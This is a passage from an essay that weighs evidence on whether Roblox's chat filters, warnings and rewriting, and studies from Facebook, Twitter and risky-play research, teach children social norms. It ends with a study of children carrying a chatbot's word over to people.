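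Freedman's procedure would be a good way to test this. Researchers could add a third group of children who see the toy locked in a clear box, with no threat or explanation, and a fourth who see the locked box and hear why the toy is off limits. Several weeks later, all the children would hear the same simple request not to touch the toy, and a stranger would leave them alone with it, now unlocked. If the third group played with it as often as the severely threatened children, locking the toy away would have encouraged rule-keeping no more than a severe threat did. If only the fourth group held back, the explanation would have made the difference, and there would be a much stronger case for a filter that gives reasons than for one that prints hash signs.

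## What filters, warnings and rewritten messages teach

Roblox has moved from replacing blocked text with hash signs to telling players which rule they broke. The company says this teaches players its rules, and it has published a few figures in support. Independent researchers have found out less about Roblox than about Facebook and Twitter, where most users are adults.

### One message on Roblox

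Joe and Hannah are ten, which is old enough to chat on Roblox. Roblox told Ofcom in 2026 that in-game chat is off by default for children under nine and on by default for those aged nine to twelve, who can talk to players under 16 and to trusted friends. Since January 2026, everyone has had to pass a facial age check before chatting.

Suppose Joe is taking too long over a block and Hannah types "Hurry tf up!", an example from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*. Her message then goes through these steps:

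1. The filter checks it before Joe sees it. Small, fast models decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a larger model that can consider the context.
2. Until March 2026, Joe would have seen only hash signs. Now the software takes out the swearing, and he sees "Hurry up!"
3. A notice tells everyone in the chat that the software has rephrased the message. Hannah also sees what Roblox does not allow.
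4. The original message still counts as a violation. If she keeps swearing, she gets a warning, which Roblox introduced in May 2025.
5. If she ignores the warning, she can't chat for a while. According to Roblox's *Why am I getting warnings in chat?*, the mutes get longer each time, and she could eventually lose her account.

Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) reports that these time-outs last from five minutes to several days, whereas repeated minor violations previously led to at most 30 minutes. Players who commit a minor violation now also get a short reminder of what Roblox expects.

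"Stupid cheat" might be treated differently, because rewriting initially applied only to profanity. Joe will probably see hash signs if the filter classes the insult as harassment, and will see the insult itself if it doesn't.

Roblox's rewriting is more open than silent rewriting, because Joe knows that Hannah typed something ruder, though not what it was, and Hannah knows that he is answering a milder message. But the reminders explain Roblox's rules rather than how Joe felt, so they are not induction in Hoffman's sense.

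Roblox calls rewriting "a steering wheel, rather than a stop sign", because players see an acceptable way to say what they meant. But rewriting could teach Hannah less than the hash signs did. With hash signs, she had to find other words if she wanted Joe to hurry. Now the software finds them for her, and the message works even though she swore. A parent commenting on Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* similarly objected that children would learn that swearing at others has no effect. Roblox's announcement includes no results for rewriting, so neither side has evidence yet.

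With speech, the software can't stop an insult before Joe hears it. Roblox (2025) describes an on-screen warning to the speaker instead, so Hannah would get both Joe's full reaction and the company's warning. Roblox (2026) reports that abuse reports per hour of speech in the United States fell by more than 50% after it launched this system. That drop is far larger than the one for text, but it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed in between.

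### What a 5% drop could mean

Roblox reports that in experiments from 2025, notifications and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. The experiments didn't include rewriting, which came later. The announcement doesn't give the number of players, their ages or the length of the experiments.

The number of filtered messages depends on three things:

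*filtered messages = messages sent × share that break a rule × share of those that the filter catches*

A 5% fall in any of them gives the same result, as these invented figures show.

| What changes | Messages sent | Share that break a rule | Share of those caught | Filtered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25,000 | 5% | 80% | 1,000 |
| Players chat less | 23,750 | 5% | 80% | 950 |
| Players break fewer rules | 25,000 | 4.75% | 80% | 950 |
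| Players evade the filter more | 25,000 | 5% | 76% | 950 |

Players who break fewer rules may have learned something, or they may only fear being muted. Roblox's figure could reflect learning, fear, evasion or less chat.

Some players evade the filter. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million messages in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, of which about 4% contained hash signs. They then studied 94 players whose messages the filter had caught before. These players split words across several lines, used code words and odd spellings, and tested what would get through. The researchers chose the 94 to find as many tricks as possible, so the study doesn't measure how common evasion is. Hash signs probably make evasion easier, because a player can see at once whether a new spelling works.

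Penalties from abuse reports on Roblox fell too, by 6%, which suggests that evasion is not the whole explanation. Joe can read a misspelt insult and report it, so these penalties should not have fallen if players had only become better at misspelling. But less chat would lower both figures, and time-outs reduce chat directly because a muted player can't send anything.

Fear of penalties could also produce a drop of this size. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on Roblox from the summer of 2024. In one, 511,304 players who had broken a rule lost access to their accounts for an hour or a day. About 27% of those suspended for an hour broke a rule again during the experiment, compared with about 25% of those suspended for a day, a relative drop of 6.7%. In the other, 262,745 players who had broken a rule for the second time in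 a month were suspended for one day or three, and the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 8.1%. The experiments varied only the length of the suspension, so any extra effect of the longer one is more likely to come from the penalty than from a better understanding of the rule.

The effect also faded, to reductions of 3.1% and 4.6% three weeks after the suspensions began. Even these figures may overstate it, because they count everyone who had reoffended since the start, including the days when only the longer suspension was still in force. Some players may just have reoffended a little later.

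These results are compatible with the toy experiments, in which the milder threat worked better in the long run. Freedman tested children after the threat had gone, while Roblox's players could still lose their accounts. The players were also older, with median ages of 20 and 22. The Roblox experiments excluded children under 13, but about 30% of the players were 13 to 16.

Other platforms give mixed evidence about penalties. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, tested the threat of suspension alone on Twitter. It warned some users who had used hateful language and followed a suspended user that they might be suspended too. Gleason and colleagues cite a finding that such warnings reduced hateful language a week later. On Wikipedia, *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found no significant difference in reoffending between people blocked for up to a day and people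 blocked for longer. But 30% of those with longer blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of the others. The blocks were not assigned at random, and more serious offenders may have received the longer ones.

### Deleted comments and second thoughts

Two large studies followed what people wrote after software had intervened. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. It hid comments above one score from readers who kept the default settings, and it deleted comments above a higher score and warned the people who wrote them.

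A comment just below one of these cut-offs is much like one just above it. If the people who wrote them go on to behave differently from each other, Facebook's action is probably the reason. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, can come close to a randomised experiment for cases near the cut-off.

Deletion had a large effect on people with no recent violations. Over the next week, Facebook hid or deleted roughly half as many of their comments as it did for people just below the cut-off (0.12 fewer per person, compared with an average of 0.23). The reduction lasted at least four weeks. These people also commented less at first, but after three weeks the researchers could no longer detect a difference, so commenting less is unlikely to explain the lasting reduction.

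Hiding comments had no measurable effect on what the people who wrote them did next. Facebook sent a warning only when it deleted a comment, so this result fits the idea that people can't learn a rule if they don't know they have broken it. But the hidden comments were also milder than the deleted ones, so the warning may not be why hiding and deleting had different effects.

Fear or evasion could still explain the results of the Facebook study. Someone who broke the rule again soon after a warning could be blocked from posting for a day. The study also counted only the rule-breaking that Facebook's software caught, so a person who had learned to disguise threats would look like someone who had stopped making them.

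Twitter's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of reflection. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly assigned 219,052 users to two groups for six weeks in early 2021. Users in one group saw a prompt to review their reply when they were about to post something offensive. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged, and the prompt itself contained no threat of a penalty. The other group saw no prompt.

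People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited the rest. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, while 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The prompted group still sent 6% fewer offensive replies (about 5.8 per person instead of 6.2) and did not send fewer replies overall.

There was some sign that the prompts changed behaviour beyond the prompted message. In the prompted group, 13% fewer people drafted at least five offensive replies. This figure counts drafts, so edits made after seeing a prompt can't explain it. But people became less likely to edit or cancel as the prompts continued, and the researchers never removed the prompts to see whether the improvement lasted.

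Twitter's result is the best evidence among these that a warning can teach something, because less chat or fear of a penalty is unlikely to explain it. But the effect was small, and the users were probably mostly adults. An adult who swears at a stranger usually knows it is rude, so the prompt mainly has to make them pause while they are angry. A nine-year-old may not know the rule yet and could learn more from a warning, or may dismiss it without reading it.

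Explanations seem to help as well. Katsaros and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Reddit in which people whose posts moderators had removed were less likely to have another removed if they received an explanation. Another study from that year found the same for people who received information about a platform's rules within a week of a removal. The Reddit result is only suggestive, because moderators who explain removals may also run friendlier communities in other ways. Platform employees also took part in the Facebook, Twitter and Roblox suspension studies. They had access to data that outsiders rarely get, but their employers had an interest in the results.

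### Switching the filter off

Facebook, Twitter and Roblox measured behaviour while the moderation was still running. To find out whether children have adopted a rule, researchers would need to remove the filter and its penalties and see whether the children still follow the rule.

The researchers could extend the earlier proposal, which compares a game that blocks insults with one that also explains why. They would add a third version that allows mild insults, mute repeat offenders in the other two, and randomly assign school classes to play one version for several months. Then they would switch off the filter for mild insults in every class and tell the children that nobody would be muted for such insults. All versions would block threats, sexual messages and personal details throughout.

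People, not software, would count the insults in each 1,000 messages the children typed, including misspelt ones and ones the filter had stopped. Each explanation for a drop in filtered messages predicts something different, compared with the classes that never had the filter:

| Explanation | While the filter is on | After it goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fewer insults per 1,000 messages | Still fewer |
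| Fear of penalties | Fewer insults per 1,000 messages | About as many |
| Evasion | About as many, but oddly spelt | About as many, spelt normally |
| Less chat | About as many, in fewer messages | About as many, as chat recovers |

A lasting drop could still come from habit rather than agreement. To find out which, the researchers could ask the teacher-permission question described earlier, replacing the teacher with the game.

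Roblox's *Revolutionizing Digital Connection* (2025) announced that players aged 13 and over who pass an age check can chat without filters with people they know and trust. The announcement doesn't report how players behave in these chats. Roblox could follow the players from its 2025 experiments into these chats and compare those who received warnings with those who didn't.

That test would be easy to run but would reveal less. Roblox still applies its rules in unfiltered chat and can suspend players who break them, so fear of suspension would remain a possible explanation. Close friends also insult each other for fun, and someone would have to read their conversations, with their consent. The test would also leave out children of Hannah's age. Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) described a plan to let under-13s add trusted contacts with a parent's permission,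 but adding a contact would not necessarily remove the filter.

A simple comparison of Roblox before and after March 2026 would be even less informative, because two months earlier the age checks had changed who could talk to whom. In KQED's *Send Pics?*, one YouTuber calls the result "the silent era of Roblox". A fall in swearing that spring might only mean fewer people were talking.

### Filters and monitoring at home

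Parents can also install software that blocks websites or reports what a child does online. Research on this software is mostly about what children see, and less about how they treat people.

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford, examined whether home filters keep sexual material away from teenagers. Their analysis of European survey data suggested a small protective effect at best. They then studied British teenagers and their parents, using an analysis planned in advance, and found no protective effect. Neither study assigned filters at random, and some parents may have installed one because their child had already seen something upsetting. Still, the results give parents little reason to rely on a filter.

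Children often dislike monitoring. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers wrote about parental control apps, and 76% gave the lowest rating. The reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and harmed their relationship with their parents. Annoyed users are more likely to write reviews, so the percentage doesn't describe children in general. But the complaints resemble what self-determination theory predicts when children experience a limit as control.

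KQED reports that some children have passed Roblox's age check by drawing on moustaches or using a video of someone else's face. Parents have also complained that the software mistook a 12-year-old for a 15-year-old, which removed the parental controls. Some parents have decided not to let their child use the chat at all.

There is also some evidence that children learn from minor trouble online. For *Dear Diary* (2016), Wisniewski and colleagues had 68 American teenagers keep a diary for two months of the risks they encountered online. The researchers concluded that milder incidents may help teenagers learn to set boundaries, resolve conflicts and feel empathy. The diaries can't show that the incidents caused any such learning, and the teenagers were older than Hannah.

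### Protection gained and practice lost

Even if learning explained the whole 5% drop, players still typed 950 messages that the filter had to block for every 1,000 it blocked before, so the filter was still providing nearly all the protection. A company therefore can't use this result to argue that children no longer need the filter, and the result only slightly supports the claim that the filter teaches them.

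The protection can extend beyond one message. In Facebook discussions with 20 or fewer comments, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment also reduced later rule-breaking by other people, who had received no warning, probably because they had nothing to retaliate against. Joe won't answer "stupid cheat" with something worse if he never sees it. Twitter's prompts had a similar but weaker effect. The share of offensive answers to prompted replies fell from 3.1% to 2.9%.

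However, filters miss many harmful messages. Kaushik and colleagues found messages involving grooming, bullying and self-harm that had got past Roblox's filter, often because the danger was clear only from the whole conversation. Protection also varies by language. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. This prevents insults in the chat but also stops players from using it to settle quarrels.

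How much social practice a child loses when a filter blocks a message depends on the message. If the filter stops an adult from asking Joe for his phone number, Joe loses no useful practice in getting along with other children. Blocking Hannah's insult does take away practice, because it also removes her fair complaint. A filter can also remove something useful when no one is quarrelling. In another of Roblox's examples, a player swears while warning a friend about a monster, and the friend sees only hash signs.

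There is a strong case for blocking threats, sexual messages and requests for personal details, whatever children learn from it. Blocking a mild insult between classmates protects them less, since one can say the same thing to the other at school the next day. Practice at complaining without being cruel may matter more in these cases, but nobody has yet measured how much of that practice a filter takes away. Roblox currently allows unfiltered chat between some teenagers who know each other, but not between ten-year-olds, who are still learning this skill.

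## What the evidence on risky play and independent mobility shows

Adults were protecting children from risk long before chat filters existed. Some schools banned running in the playground, safety standards limited the height of climbing frames, and many parents stopped letting their children walk to school alone. Research on these changes is about physical risk, but some studies also measured how children treated each other. If children who climb, wrestle and roam got on better with others, it would be more plausible that children also need some social risk, such as quarrels without software stepping in.

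### Risks, hazards and fear

The Norwegian researcher Ellen Sandseter watched children play, interviewed them about it, and sorted their risky play into six categories:

- great heights, such as climbing a tree
- high speed, such as swinging as fast as possible
- dangerous tools, such as knives and saws
- dangerous elements, such as deep water or a fire pit
- rough-and-tumble play, such as play fighting
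- disappearing or getting lost, such as exploring without an adult

People who defend risky play still want to protect children from some dangers. *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* (Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a risk, which a child can recognise and weigh up before deciding what to do, from a hazard, which the child can't assess. *Position Statement on Active Outdoor Play* (Tremblay, Casey Gray and colleagues, 2015) similarly defines a hazard as a source of harm that isn't obvious to the child. For example, a high branch is a risk because a child can see how far she might fall, but a rotten branch that looks sound is a hazard.

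Playground safety standards have dealt with both hidden and visible dangers. Equipment that trapped children's heads or strangled them was once the main cause of death on playgrounds, and such deaths are now extremely rare. But Canadian standards also limit the height of play equipment, a danger that children can see.

How risky something is also depends on the child. *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) describes two Irish children at the same tree. An eight-year-old girl found the lowest branch scary and exciting, while a seven-year-old boy climbed to the top and said how easy it was.

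In 2011, Sandseter and the psychologist Leif Kennair argued that thrilling play protects children against phobias. The idea resembles exposure therapy, in which people face what frightens them a little at a time. A girl who is afraid of heights climbs to the lowest branch of a tree and finds that she can cope with the fear. The next day that branch frightens her less, so she tries a higher one. She also gets better at climbing and at judging what she can manage. If an adult forbids the tree, she never finds out that she could have coped. Helen Dodd and Kathryn Lester later applied similar reasoning to childhood anxiety more generally.

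Observations of children fit the theory. Ramsden and colleagues quote one in which a four-year-old named Sam struggled about two metres up a thin tree and told himself, "I really did dare that!" Four studies in their review linked risky play in general with better mental health or well-being. But three of the four measured children only once, so the link may exist just because confident children climb more trees. A proper test would measure children's fears before and after months of riskier play, and compare them with children who played as usual.

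### What 74 studies found

Ramsden and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of outdoor risky play and rated only 18 (24%) as high quality. Of those, 14 relied on interviews or observation without statistics, and four were quantitative. Five papers reported on randomised trials, but they covered only three trials. Five studies followed children over time. The effects in the quantitative studies were consistently small.

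The studies measured such different things that the reviewers couldn't average the results. Instead, they counted how many studies found better or worse outcomes, so a study of 32 children had the same weight as one of 13,000. They then graded each outcome by combining this count with findings from interviews and observations. A "high positive" grade means mainly that the quantitative and qualitative results were in the same direction. For example, the link between general risky play and social outcomes got this grade from two quantitative studies, with 108 children in total, and two small qualitative ones.

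**Aggression** is the outcome with the clearest evidence against risky play, although nearly all of that evidence concerns rough-and-tumble play. In 12 studies, children who did more play fighting tended to be more aggressive. Most of this research was of low quality, and many of the researchers may have mistaken play for aggression. To tell them apart, an observer has to judge from the children's body language and sounds whether both are enjoying it. Ramsden and colleagues note that older methods weren't designed to capture this.

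Two of the studies found the link only among children their classmates disliked. Playmates may take a shove from a popular child as a joke and shove back, but take the same shove from a disliked child as an attack. Or classmates may dislike some children because those children can't keep a play fight friendly.

The 2015 review by Brussoni and colleagues had not found that rough play generally went with aggression, but it included only two studies on the question, with mixed results. In one, which observed 82 boys, about 2% of physical play fights led to aggression within three minutes. The newer review reached a less favourable conclusion mostly because it included more old research, since 11 of its 12 studies had come out by 2010. At least two of the 12 also used the same 94 children, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

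The earlier review also drew a stronger conclusion than its evidence justified. It graded all its evidence "very low" except the findings of one trial on physical activity, which it graded "moderate", yet it concluded that its findings supported promoting risky play. One of its authors was from the company Bienenstock Natural Playgrounds. Ramsden and colleagues reviewed about three times as much research and found that it didn't allow firm conclusions.

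**Cognition** has been studied much less, in only five quantitative papers, four of them on rough-and-tumble play. Of those four, one found that children who played roughly with their fathers had better working memory, two found worse attention or self-control among children who did or wanted more rough play, and one found no link. The fifth paper reported better concentration after a programme of risky play at school.

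None of the five measured creativity. The claim that risky play makes children more creative rests on interviews and observation, mostly in places where adults had provided loose parts, meaning movable objects such as tyres and crates. At a Dutch after-school club, one child used a parasol as a satellite and a barrel as a rocket. Children can do more with a barrel than with a slide, so their play plausibly became more inventive, but nobody in these studies tested whether they had better ideas once the objects were gone.

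**Risk competence**, the ability to judge and handle danger, is the outcome that the fear theory most directly predicts. Qualitative studies often describe it. At a Canadian forest kindergarten, children checked the ground below a tree and wiggled its lower branches before climbing. At a primary school in New Zealand, a tyre knocked a child over, and the principal asked, "do you ban the whole thing because someone got hit by a tyre?" The school kept the tyres, and the children learned to watch out for them.

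Risky play may teach children to handle risk, but two studies of young children don't establish that it does. In one, children aged four to six took part in a 14-week programme of risky play. They became better than a comparison group at spotting risks in a computer test, but researchers who watched them in the playground saw no improvement. In the other, of 862 children aged three to five, those who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, although the difference was small among children with good self-control.

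**Social skills** matter most for the comparison with AI, but the interview findings and the measurements differ. Teachers in several countries reported that children cooperated more, helped younger ones and played with children they had previously ignored. Quantitative studies of rough-and-tumble play had mixed results. Some linked it to better social problem-solving or popularity among boys or popular children, but not among girls or disliked children. A small study at Canadian childcare centres found fewer problems between children after the outdoor space was redesigned. The two randomised trials that measured social outcomes are better evidence because researchers chose at random which schools got a riskier playground.

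### Two trials of riskier playgrounds

*The Sydney playground project* (Bundy, Naughton and colleagues, 2011) describes the plan for the first trial, which took place at 12 Catholic primary schools near Sydney. For 13 weeks, six schools put out recycled objects with no obvious use in play, such as car tyres, milk crates and cardboard boxes. The researchers preferred heavy or awkward objects, because children might need to ask each other for help moving them. They also chose objects whose dangers a child could easily see and manage. Parents and teachers at these schools attended a two-hour workshop on the benefits of letting children take some risks. The other six schools kept their usual breaks.

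*Sydney playground project* (Bundy, Engelen and colleagues, 2017) reported results for 226 children aged five to seven. Children with the new materials gained 1.8 minutes a day of moderate or vigorous activity during breaks, compared with children at the other schools. They also seemed to spend more time playing (effect size 0.27), but the difference was not statistically significant.

*A Systematic Review of Research into the Impact of Loose Parts Play* (Gibson, Cornell and Gill, 2017) reports the social results from a manuscript that was then unpublished. The researchers had filmed each child for 15 minutes, asked teachers to rate the children's social skills, and used pictures to ask the children how well others accepted them. They found no significant difference in social skills, acceptance or number of playmates. Yet teachers at the schools with new materials told the researchers that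 behaviour, social skills and creativity had improved.

The teachers may have noticed something that the tests missed, but they may also have expected an improvement because the workshop had told them about the benefits of risk. The researchers chose the number of children to detect a medium-sized effect on physical activity, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect on social skills. The trial by Bundy and colleagues has a score of 5 out of 10 in the physiotherapy database PEDro, partly because the people measuring the outcomes were not blinded to which schools had the new materials.

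The second trial was larger and longer, and it changed the rules as well as the equipment. *Change of school playground environment on bullying* (Farmer, Williams and colleagues, 2017) studied 840 children aged six to nine at 16 primary schools in New Zealand. Eight schools, chosen at random, made their playgrounds riskier, while the other eight changed nothing. The first eight let children climb trees, play-fight, ride bicycles and go out in the rain, and added loose parts such as tree stumps and plastic pipes. Some also built mounds or let the grass grow long.

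Children answered questions at the start, after one year and after two. The questionnaire used cartoons and avoided the word "bullying", so a child could report a shove without deciding whether it was bullying. Parents and teachers filled in their own versions. Most of the results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups of schools. For example, if 40% of children in the ordinary schools said they were pushed, an odds ratio of 1.33 would mean about 47% in the riskier schools did. The table gives the main results reported by Gibson and colleagues.

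| Answer | Odds ratio in riskier schools | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Child is happy at school, after two years | 1.64 | 1.20–2.25 |
| Child plays with more children, after one year | 1.66 | 1.29–2.15 |
| Child plays with others, after two years | 1.00 | 0.59–1.70 |
| Child gets pushed or shoved, after two years | 1.33 | 1.03–1.71 |
| Child tells a teacher about bullying, after two years | 0.69 | 0.52–0.92 |
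| Child suffers verbal abuse at playtime | 0.97 | 0.73–1.29 |
| Child gets left out at playtime | 1.14 | 0.69–1.90 |
| Parent says the child has been bullied | 1.60 | 0.97–2.65 |

Ramsden and colleagues class both trials as finding no significant social effect. That fits the Sydney results, but the New Zealand results are more mixed. Children in the riskier schools were happier after two years, but they also got pushed more and were less likely to say they liked their classmates. Parents reported happier relationships after one year and less happy ones after two. Teachers noticed more bullying after one year and more exclusion after two, though they still considered the school safe. The researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. The children alone answered ten questions at each of two follow-ups, and chance would produce about one significant difference in those 20 comparisons.

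The most interesting result for norm learning is that there was more pushing but children told teachers about it less. Farmer and colleagues suggest that the children had become more resilient, and so didn't need a teacher when someone shoved them. This would fit Killen and Turiel's finding that children negotiate more when no teacher is present. But the schools had also told children that rough play was now allowed, so a child upset by a shove may keep quiet because she thinks the teacher will do nothing. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask what happened after the shove, for example whether the other child apologised or did it again.

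Children in the schools with the new playgrounds were less likely to tell a teacher about bullying, but they reported about as much verbal abuse and exclusion as children in the other schools, and more pushing. These results, shown in the table, don't support the announcement by University of Otago (2017) that the playgrounds led to "children feeling less bullied".

### How far children may go alone

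Independent mobility, the freedom to travel and play in public places without an adult, belongs to Sandseter's category of disappearing or getting lost. Researchers usually measure it by *mobility licence* or *home range*. A mobility licence is a parent's permission to do a particular thing alone, such as cross a main road, take a local bus or go out after dark. Home range is how far from home the child may go. Both measures normally describe what parents allow, but a child may stay closer to home or go further without telling anyone.

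Children in several countries have little of this freedom. *Go Play Outside!* (Brussoni, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys in England in which 86% of children aged 7 to 11 could travel to school alone in 1971, 35% in 1990 and 25% in 2010. In an Australian study, about a third of children aged 8 to 12 had a range of less than one block. When deciding how far a child could go, parents in 16 countries worried most about traffic, then about strangers.

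*A Cross-Sectional Description of Parental Perceptions and Practices Related to Risky Play* (Jelleyman, McPhee and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 survey of 2,003 parents in New Zealand. Many of these parents thought risk was good for children but didn't allow much of it. About three-quarters agreed that exposure to real risk helps children develop, yet 73% of those with a child aged 5 to 12 said the child seldom or never did four or more of the risky activities on a list. The laundry brand Persil paid for the survey, and only about 15% of the parents invited gave usable answers, so the exact percentages may be off.

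The link between independent mobility and physical activity is the best-supported finding in this field. Of the 14 studies that Ramsden and colleagues reviewed, 13 found that children with more freedom were more active. The difference can be small. In one study, more freedom was associated with 4.4 extra minutes of moderate or vigorous activity on weekdays for boys and 2.4 for girls. The link exists partly because children who are allowed to walk to a friend's house get some exercise on the way. Energetic children may also ask to go out more.

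Much less is known about friendships. The 2015 review included one study of 251 children aged 7 to 12. Those with more independence met other children to play more often and spent less time with relatives and the children of their parents' friends. Children in a Swedish study said that walking or cycling home made it easier to see a friend after school. Independent mobility therefore probably gives children more time together without adults, which they need for the kind of practice that Piaget and Gray considered important. Neither study tested whether children treated each other more fairly as a result.

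On well-being, Ramsden and colleagues found only two quantitative studies, with conflicting results. A Hong Kong study of 281 children aged 6 to 12 found that those whose parents let them cross roads alone were less happy. The researchers thought this was because the children wanted company. The children enjoyed walking more than being driven, but those who travelled to school alone were less happy on the way than those who went with an adult. Independent travel after school made no difference to happiness.

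The other study surveyed 2,291 Canadian parents of children aged 7 to 10. Children with a larger home range showed less distress, but mobility licences made no difference. The two studies may not contradict each other. A child may cross a road alone because no parent is free to walk with her, while a child with a large home range may be going out to meet friends. This explanation is a guess, and two studies are too few to settle the question.

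### The claim that lost independence harms mental health

In 2023, Peter Gray, the anthropologist David Lancy and the psychologist David Bjorklund argued in the *Journal of Pediatrics* that this loss of freedom is a primary cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among young Americans. Over several decades, they wrote, children have had fewer chances to play, roam and do other things without adults directing them, while their mental health has got worse.

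Researchers have proposed two ways in which losing independent activity could harm children's mental health. Independent activity makes children happy at the time, and it builds abilities they need later. A child who gets lost and finds her way home learns that she can solve problems herself, a belief that psychologists call an internal locus of control. People who lack this belief are more prone to anxiety and depression. The researchers also draw on self-determination theory, because playing without adults can meet a child's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness at once.

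Each step is plausible, and the long decline in independence is well documented, at least in England. The link between the two trends is the weakest part, because many other things changed over the same decades, including schoolwork, family life, screens and how readily people seek help for a mental illness. Any trend that has risen or fallen steadily since the 1970s would fit about as well.

The timing is also a problem for the hypothesis. In England, the share of children allowed to travel to school alone fell by 61 percentage points between 1971 and 2010, but 51 points of that fall had happened by 1990. American surveys show a particularly steep rise in teenage depression after about 2012. Gray and his colleagues could reply that England is not the United States, that the damage may take years to appear, or that children lost other freedoms later. These replies are reasonable, but they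 make the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any timing could then fit it.

The Hong Kong and Canadian studies offer better evidence because they compare individual children. If lost independence were a major cause of distress, children with less independence should usually be more distressed. The Canadian study found this for home range, but neither study found it for mobility licences, and in the Hong Kong study children with permission to cross roads were more distressed. The Canadian result could also mean that distress reduces independence, since parents may keep an anxious child closer to home. The hypothesis could still be right, but the evidence for it is mostly that two trends happened at the same time.

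A stronger test would randomly offer some families help in giving their children more independence. Brussoni and colleagues planned a similar trial in Canada, with 501 mothers of children aged 6 to 12. Some would use an online tool or attend a workshop about risk, and the others would read the position statement on outdoor play. But the main outcomes were the mothers' tolerance of risk and whether they met a goal they had set themselves. To test Gray's claim, researchers would also have to follow the children's mental health for several years.

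### From climbing trees to chat

None of this research tested AI, so applying it to chat filters means assuming that removing social risk affects children the same way as removing physical risk. The best-supported finding, that children get exercise by walking to school, is irrelevant to what Hannah may type. The New Zealand trial is more relevant because the schools relaxed a rule about how children could treat each other. If relaxing a chat filter had similar results, Hannah and Joe might enjoy the game more, insult each other more often and tell adults less, but they wouldn't necessarily get better at making up after an argument.

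Risky play and insults also differ in who gets hurt. A girl who climbs too high has chosen to climb and mainly endangers herself, whereas when Hannah calls Joe a stupid cheat, she takes the risk and he gets hurt. The closest physical comparison is play fighting, in which either child can hurt the other, but a play fight stays friendly because each can see whether the other is still laughing. Joe can't see Hannah's face in a text chat, so he is less able to tell a joke from an attack. The studies that linked rough play to aggression only among disliked children are also worrying, because those children might also do worst in a chat without a filter.

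The fear theory applies more readily to Joe than to Hannah. If he never sees an insult, he may keep dreading them, whereas a few mild ones from a friend could teach him that he can cope. But learning to cope with insults is different from learning not to use them, so even proof that risky play makes children braver wouldn't show that it makes them treat others more fairly.

The distinction between risks and hazards is still useful for thinking about filters. An adult who pretends to be ten years old is a hazard, because Hannah has no good way to see the danger. A mild insult from a classmate is closer to a risk, because Joe knows who sent it and can answer, leave or complain to a teacher. The same insult may be too much for a child whose whole class insults him every day. The Sydney researchers could check a tyre for safety before any child touched it, but the safety of a message depends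 partly on who receives it, and a filter may have very little information about that child.

Playground injury statistics have the same weakness as Roblox's count of filtered messages, which can fall just because players chat less. In Canada, hospital admissions for playground injuries fell from 45.8 to 32.7 per 100,000 children between the mid-1990s and 2011–12. Brussoni and colleagues think that safety measures may have helped, but that children may also have spent less time on playgrounds, possibly because the equipment had become boring.

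## Whether children carry lessons from machines over to people

In a playground, children practise with the people they are learning to get along with, but what a child learns from talking to a chatbot affects other people only if it carries over to how the child treats them. Some parents worry that children who order a voice assistant about will start talking to people the same way. The designers of practice programs such as Lilo, the simulated group chat described earlier, hope that good habits will carry over too. Sceptics doubt that good or bad habits carry over much, because children know that a machine isn't a person.

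### Talking to machines and to people

From an early age, children adjust how they talk to suit the listener. Two-year-olds explain themselves differently to an unfamiliar adult than to a parent, and young bilingual children switch languages depending on whom they are with. Hannah could just as easily have one manner for chatbots and another for friends.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from an experiment with a made-up word. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, had an animated character on a tablet talk to 22 children aged five to ten. The character, whose words were chosen by a researcher in another room, told the children that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to use the word. Other speakers then slowed down in the same way,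 without anyone reminding the children what to say.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second animated character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A researcher the child hadn't met before | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent, later at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children said the word matter-of-factly to the second character, but 11 of the 13 who used it with a parent made a game of it. One girl beamed and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it. When the researcher asked a question slowly, most children waited politely for it to end and then answered.

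Most children used the machine's word with a parent within minutes, which counts against the sceptics, but the result with the researcher supports them. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children learn such routines quickly but are selective about where they use them. That seems right for this word, but with only 22 children, the true share who would use it with a stranger could plausibly be from about 5% to 40%.

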